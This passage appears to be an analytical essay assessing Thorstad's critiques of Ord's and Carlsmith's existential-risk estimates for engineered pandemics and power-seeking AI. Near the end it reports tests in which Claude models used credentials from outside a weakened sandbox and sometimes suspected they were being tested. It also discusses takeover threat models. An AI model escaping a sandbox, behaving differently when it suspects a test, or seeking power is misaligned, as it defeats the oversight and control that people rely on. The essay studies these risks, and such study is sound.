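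Thorstad agrees with most of what Ord says about weak safeguards. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has a tiny staff and no effective way to check that its members comply. Companies that make synthetic DNA screen only about 80 percent of orders. But weak safeguards only show how we might fail to prevent a catastrophe if the danger is real, and Thorstad wanted an argument about how large the danger is.

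### Aum Shinrikyo

To show that some people would want to kill everyone, Ord cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He writes that it sought "the destruction of humanity". Its chemical attacks killed 22 people and injured thousands, and it tried and failed to make a weapon from anthrax. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also write that the cult wanted biological weapons to cause extinction.

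Thorstad says this is false, and that the research shows it clearly enough that he finds it hard to understand why Ord repeats it. By his account, the cult expected an apocalypse that would kill nonbelievers. Its members planned to survive and rebuild their own communities, Japan, and eventually the rest of the world. JWS, a commenter who was otherwise critical of the biology posts, thought Thorstad had tested this example successfully.

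The correction matters because effective altruists use this example so often. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also name the Gaia Liberation Front, which called for human extinction in the name of nature, and R.I.S.E., a group that wanted to kill most of humanity. But they add that no such group has yet had the means to cause a catastrophe. One could also answer that a cult hoping to spare its own members might release something it could not control. If so, the risk depends less on intent and more on whether anybody could make such a pathogen, a point on which Thorstad found Ord's argument missing.

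### Do most experts disagree with Ord?

In Part 13, Thorstad writes that "most experts are deeply skeptical" of Ord's figure. A commenter called ClimateDoc checked the evidence in Part 10 and found two papers by a total of seven authors, plus a panel of four experts convened by one of those authors. Thorstad called his claim uncontroversial and asked Laas to confirm it publicly. JWS replied that Thorstad might well be right, but that he was making the kind of overconfident claim he criticises in others.

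The researchers Thorstad relies on also worry about more than his use of their work suggests. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) reports on a King's College London workshop that asked whether fears about the field were realistic or exaggerated. In *The experiments we're doing today are riskier than they've ever been* (2022), Lentzos told The Biologist about an "explosion" of high-risk research. Someone can hold that view and still think extinction very unlikely, but it makes Lentzos hard to cite as evidence that experts are generally unconcerned.

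The best numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of short-range prediction, and 80 experts on various threats. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, written with the institute, gives the median answers about engineered pathogens:

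| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |

Ord's 1 in 30 is about 3 times the experts' figure for extinction and about 330 times the superforecasters'. Both comparisons somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because the XPT forecasts cover only extinction by 2100, while Ord's estimate runs to 2120 and includes collapse and dystopia. His number should therefore be higher even if everyone agreed about the facts.

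In Part 11, Thorstad noted that the superforecasters had cut their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 0.01 percent during the tournament. JWS complained that Thorstad left out the experts, who had raised theirs from 0.7 to 1 percent. This was a serious omission in a series where Thorstad asks effective altruists to defer to experts. JWS also doubted that the gap between 1 percent and 3.3 percent amounts to deep scepticism. The gap is about a factor of three, and Ord said his own numbers could be wrong by that much.

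The experts' figure is weak evidence too. Only 14 participants counted as biorisk experts; 8 of them were graduate students, and 7 answered the final survey. About 42 percent of all the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Williams and the institute recruited partly through organisations that study existential risk, and they told a reader that their experts were probably more worried than, say, people at a large health-security conference.

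The superforecasters' strong record is on short-range questions, so it is limited evidence that their forecasts for 2100 are better than the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on the 38 near-term tournament questions resolved by mid-2025. That result gives us no reason to prefer either group's view of 2100.

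In the table, the experts' and superforecasters' medians differ by a factor of less than three for a pathogen that kills 1 percent of humanity, about four for one that kills 10 percent, and a hundred for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its 10-percent median is crude, but it suggests that the experts expect about one in three of the 10-percent disasters to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in 80. So they disagree mostly about whether an enormous disaster would end humanity, which is also the step where Thorstad finds Ord's argument weakest. The participants did not debate this step because the organisers feared that written reasoning about extinction would spread dangerous ideas, and asked only for numbers.

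Williams also noticed that the median expert expected no bioweapon attack with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, yet gave extinction by 2100 a 1 percent chance. Perhaps the experts had not considered the two answers together, or were thinking of other routes to extinction, such as an AI that releases a pathogen. Most of the risk might also come after 2050, as one would expect from Byrnes's objection.

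Other sources partly support Thorstad. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that scientific progress alone doesn't justify exaggerating the threat of bioterrorism. 80,000 Hours, in *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, acknowledges that few people in the wider field work specifically on catastrophic risks and engineered pandemics, though this may reflect their funding and training as much as their beliefs. Nobody has surveyed a representative sample of biosecurity experts about existential catastrophe, and the institute says it is unclear whom such a sample should include. Thorstad may be right about what most of these experts think, but until he shows it, he can't use their opinion to explain why Ord's claim needs extraordinary evidence.

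### Language models since 2024

When Thorstad wrote Parts 15 and 16 in 2024, there was little evidence that language models made biological attacks easier. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks*, had teams at the research organisation RAND play attackers planning an operation. Walsh (2024), in an article on the study, reports that a team's membership seemed to matter more than its access to a language model. At the end of that year, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the research as young and often speculative, and found no immediate risk from the models then available.

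Researchers at RAND soon took a more worried view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They challenged the common assumption that attackers would fail for lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up in the lab and rarely write down. They argued that this assumption creates a false sense of security, and that three models from 2024 could already put much of this skill into words.

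*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Those with models were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, and about 90 percent of participants said the safeguards gave them little trouble.

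Solving problems on a screen is different from working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial of hands-on work, found no significant difference in how many novices completed the whole series of tasks with and without language models. This supports the older view that practical skill is a barrier, but only for novices using mid-2025 models, and models have improved a great deal since.

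The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched expert teams on a test of solving laboratory problems in virology. The experts also thought that tighter control of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would together bring the risk back close to 0.3 percent.

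A fivefold increase is a good reason to want those safeguards, and it weakens any argument that assumes few people can do this work. But an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000 worldwide. Even a large rise in the chance of such an epidemic supports Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 only if some of these epidemics could grow into a catastrophe many thousands of times larger.

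## AI risk: the Carlsmith report, and whether a small chance is enough

AI contributes more to Ord's total than all the other threats combined, but he reaches his 1 in 10 by multiplying two broad guesses, which leaves a critic little to examine. In Parts 6 to 8, Thorstad turns to a more detailed estimate from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on existential risks. Carlsmith breaks the danger into six premises and gives a probability for each.

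### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. He asks how likely it is that by 2070 we lose control of such systems and they permanently disempower humanity.

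Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of a draft of the report, and Carlsmith published them with the reviewers' probabilities in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Thorstad was one of the reviewers. The table compares his probabilities with those of Carlsmith and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most worried reviewers. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

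| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 75% | 77% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% | 75% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 90% |
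| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 0.5% | 95% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 0.00002% | 44% |

Carlsmith's six numbers multiply to 0.051, or about 1 in 20. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

The estimate is a product, so changing one premise's probability changes the result in the same proportion. Lowering only the third of Carlsmith's numbers, from 40 percent to Thorstad's 0.1 percent, reduces the product by a factor of 400, from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 7,800. Using Thorstad's 0.5 percent instead of 40 percent for the fifth premise reduces it by another factor of 80. These two premises account for most of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and Thorstad's.

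Carlsmith lists several ways the method can mislead. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to shrink the product. They may also fail to imagine what the world would look like if the earlier premises came true. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry about multiplying many steps, gave an overall estimate of 65 percent, well above the product of his own answers.

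Carlsmith doesn't claim much precision either. When he tried low and high values for every premise, his result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. He also warns that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom already worry about it.

### Useful power and sought power

After some general remarks on AI risk in Part 6, Thorstad concentrates on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as power and resources. Carlsmith's third and fourth premises both depend on it. If almost any ambitious goal gives a system a reason to seek power, it will be hard to build systems that don't seek power, and some of the systems people use will seek it. Thorstad complains that Carlsmith mostly asserts this claim when he needs to argue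 for it.

He states the complaint most carefully in a later paper. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, on which some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad thinks that this one word hides two large steps, and he gives each claim a name:

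- **Goal Realization:** power would help many agents to achieve their goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** many would be likely to seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad regards Goal Realization as almost trivial. In his posts on Carlsmith, he observed that taking power from humanity would help even a toddler or a toad get what it wants. But an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one of them. Money would help Thorstad with many things, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people seek power over the whole world, and most wouldn't want it. Carlsmith's case for catastrophe requires AI systems to care so little about humanity that they would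 accept its ruin to achieve their goals, and Thorstad could not find an argument for that.

Carlsmith has since conceded that the discussion of instrumental convergence is one of the weakest parts of his report, though he pointed out that the report does discuss how to make seeking power not worthwhile for an AI. He also responded to the comparison with people. He argues that hardly anyone devotes their life to founding a billion-dollar company, because it takes too much effort and will probably fail, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An agent's restraint may therefore only reflect the difficulty of getting power, and a system that could take over easily would have much less reason to hold back. For weaker systems, Carlsmith thinks there is no very clean argument, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

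This answer works for people who refrain from seeking power because it is hard, but not for someone who wouldn't rob the bank under any circumstances. The dispute therefore depends on whether advanced AI systems will have anything like Thorstad's scruples.

Those who doubt it usually give two reasons. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when a simple agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. An agent may also learn a goal that works in training but goes wrong elsewhere. One agent that learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts such examples but thinks they depend heavily on the agents' simplicity. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up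 the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That is decent evidence that language models understand which methods people would find unacceptable, but weak evidence about how a model would act, since it can describe the right behaviour in a conversation and do something else during a long task.

### From blog posts to papers

Part 8 finishes the discussion of the Carlsmith report, and the next posts in the series are about biology. In May 2023, Thorstad wrote that he would probably return to AI risk but didn't want to give it as much attention as effective altruists had been giving it. He also felt that his blog had drifted too far from academic work, where he saw his comparative advantage. He has since made much of his case about AI in two papers.

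In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than any human. This would require each improvement to speed up the next over many rounds, and Thorstad argues that defenders of the idea have not supported this assumption. Research tends to get harder as a field uses up its easy discoveries. A few slow steps, such as running experiments or making chips, can hold up everything else. Large increases in computing power also often bring only modest gains in ability. If Thorstad is right, this weakens Carlsmith's argument less than one might expect, because Carlsmith says he puts less weight on extremely rapid progress than some other writers do. Slower progress would mainly affect the fifth premise, by giving people more time to notice and correct failures.

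The other paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, deals with attempts to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes the same case against the best-known attempt, a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. One state is being switched off, which the agent can never leave. If you shuffle any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, most of the shuffles make it better for the agent to stay on, because it can reach many states by staying on and only one by shutting down. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

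Thorstad replies that "power" in this model means only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too. He also argues that counting states can lead to absurd conclusions. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there, and we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If this is absurd because a clever agent would see that all those states are much the same, then we can't infer much about shutdown from the number of states either.

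His best objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and shuffling them is a poor guide to which values it is likely to have. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one. This is a convincing reply to an argument that relies on counting alone. But the man got his values from his genes and upbringing, and we need experiments to find out whether training gives AI systems good values as reliably.

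Thorstad has said he chooses which arguments to criticize largely by whether they have appeared in leading journals and conferences. His papers are therefore a fair test of the published arguments, but a weaker guide to the whole case for concern. He claims only that these leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

### What the evidence of late 2026 changes

The independent evaluator METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

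By contrast, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article in Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

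The METR estimate is evidence against the view that AI cannot yet do much to speed up AI research, but it bears less on Thorstad's argument about growth. A single doubling of the pace is compatible with either an explosion or a burst that fades as the easier gains run out, and the 88 percent figure looks like the sort of bottleneck he describes. His doubts would be much harder to maintain if the pace kept doubling.

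In his review, he put the chance of strong incentives to build planning systems at 20 percent, an estimate that has held up less well. AI companies now compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, although Carlsmith's premise also requires the systems to understand how power works.

Newer evidence covers how models behave. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, published by Help Net Security in November 2026, describes tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Mythos 5 could presumably have explained why a model shouldn't do this, so the result undercuts Thorstad's inference from what GPT-4o said about tumours. The large drop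 supports his side, because it suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

None of these tests shows a model seeking power over humanity. Using a stray password to finish a task is at most a small case of Goal Pursuit, and the tests don't resolve Thorstad's doubt about the step from there to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

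### Whether 1 percent is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks much of this dispute misses what matters for decisions. A small probability of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else in expected value, so showing that a catastrophe is unlikely does not show that we can ignore it. Chappell accuses Thorstad of a "best model fallacy", which means deciding which account of the future is probably true and then acting as if the others had no chance. On this view, cutting an estimate from 10 percent to 1 percent would change very little about what we should do.

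Thorstad replied in December 2025, in Part 10 of *Epistemics*. He calls the move the "nontrivial probability gambit". A longtermist who can't show that a claim is likely gives it a modest probability, such as 1 percent, and argues that the stakes are large enough for even that chance to matter. He compares it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. The usual answer is that we can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Anybody can keep naming such possibilities, so we need evidence of how likely each one is before we can choose between them.

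Thorstad adds that each use of the gambit lowers the probability of the case for longtermism, which needs several bold claims to be true together. One is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall dramatically and stay low for perhaps a million years or more. Others concern how many people will live in the future and whether tiny probabilities should guide our choices. If each claim has a 1 percent chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that three are all true is one in a million. For eight claims it is 1 in 10^16, which is below the threshold at which Bradley Monton, a philosopher Thorstad cites, would ignore a possibility.

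In the comments, Chappell said Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used 1 percent to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thinks the true figure is negligible. He also objected to where Thorstad placed the burden of proof. People disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, he argued, so Thorstad can't treat his own priors as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. Another commenter, David Mathers, added that expecting lower risk in the future is not arbitrary, because most people want to avoid disasters and will work to prevent them.

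Chappell's objection about priors is good, but so is Thorstad's point about repetition, at least against the longtermist case that depends on vast future populations. Thorstad's point has much less force against a case that counts only people alive today, such as the one Chappell made in January 2026 in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*. Chappell argues that humanity will develop superintelligent AI sooner or later, and that we should allow at least a 1 percent chance of it within five years. He adds that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long, and that even slow progress could gradually take power out of human hands. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions, but doesn't say which.

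A reader called fergusq rejected the 1 percent estimate. He thought the prior for any given decade should be far lower, and that language models were not a step towards superintelligence. Chappell answered that a decade of surprising progress, in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, is much more likely to produce superintelligence than an arbitrary decade. The METR estimate has since strengthened that answer. fergusq also argued that even with a 1 percent chance, more work on AI safety would be a poor use of resources, because many people already do it and nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. Another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out that ten years without superintelligence would be consistent with both a forecast of 2 percent and one of 1 in 50,000. That is true, so Thorstad's very low numbers are just as hard to test as Chappell's.

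But Chappell's argument has a gap, because his 1 percent is the chance that superintelligence arrives, and the chance of a catastrophe is smaller. If superintelligence had a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone, the risk within five years would be 1 in 1,000, or about 8 million expected deaths among people now alive. That would justify a great deal of caution. Thorstad's answers in his review of Carlsmith imply a risk of about 1 in 4.5 million by 2070. If we treat that too as the chance that everyone dies, it comes to about 1,800 expected deaths over several decades, far fewer than many ordinary causes of death produce. So an inflated estimate can matter a great deal even to someone who accepts Chappell's reasoning, but only if the correct figure is thousands of times lower.

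### Thorstad's own number

This makes it awkward that Thorstad seldom gives his own estimate. In a comment on Part 10, he said that his academic readers don't want to hear his personal probabilities, and that referees would rightly object that he hadn't supported them well enough in his papers. He calls an argument "inconclusive" so that readers can decide for themselves how badly it fails. He says most of these readers are more sceptical than he is. One journal editor rejected his paper on power-seeking because the arguments it criticised seemed too weak to deserve a reply.

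These are good reasons for leaving an estimate out of a philosophy paper, but they are less convincing in a series about other people's estimates, because readers can't tell how exaggerated an estimate is without some idea of what it should have been.

The numbers Thorstad did give, in his review of Carlsmith, met with some ridicule. Commenting on the reviews on the forum LessWrong, one reader "guffawed" at his figure of 0.00002 percent and advised him to practise calibration. Another defended very low probabilities in principle but still found some of the reviewers' figures ridiculous.

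The review's estimate is also hard to reconcile with what Thorstad has said elsewhere. He has put the total risk this century a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6, which is about 1 in 600. If power-seeking AI contributes only 1 in 4.5 million by 2070, nearly all of that total has to come from later decades, from other dangers of AI, or from threats such as pandemics and climate change, which he also thinks effective altruists exaggerate. Thorstad has said that even a 1 percent chance of extinction this century would be frightening. His 1 in 600 is about a sixth of that, and it would be enough for Chappell's argument, although the figure in his review would not be.
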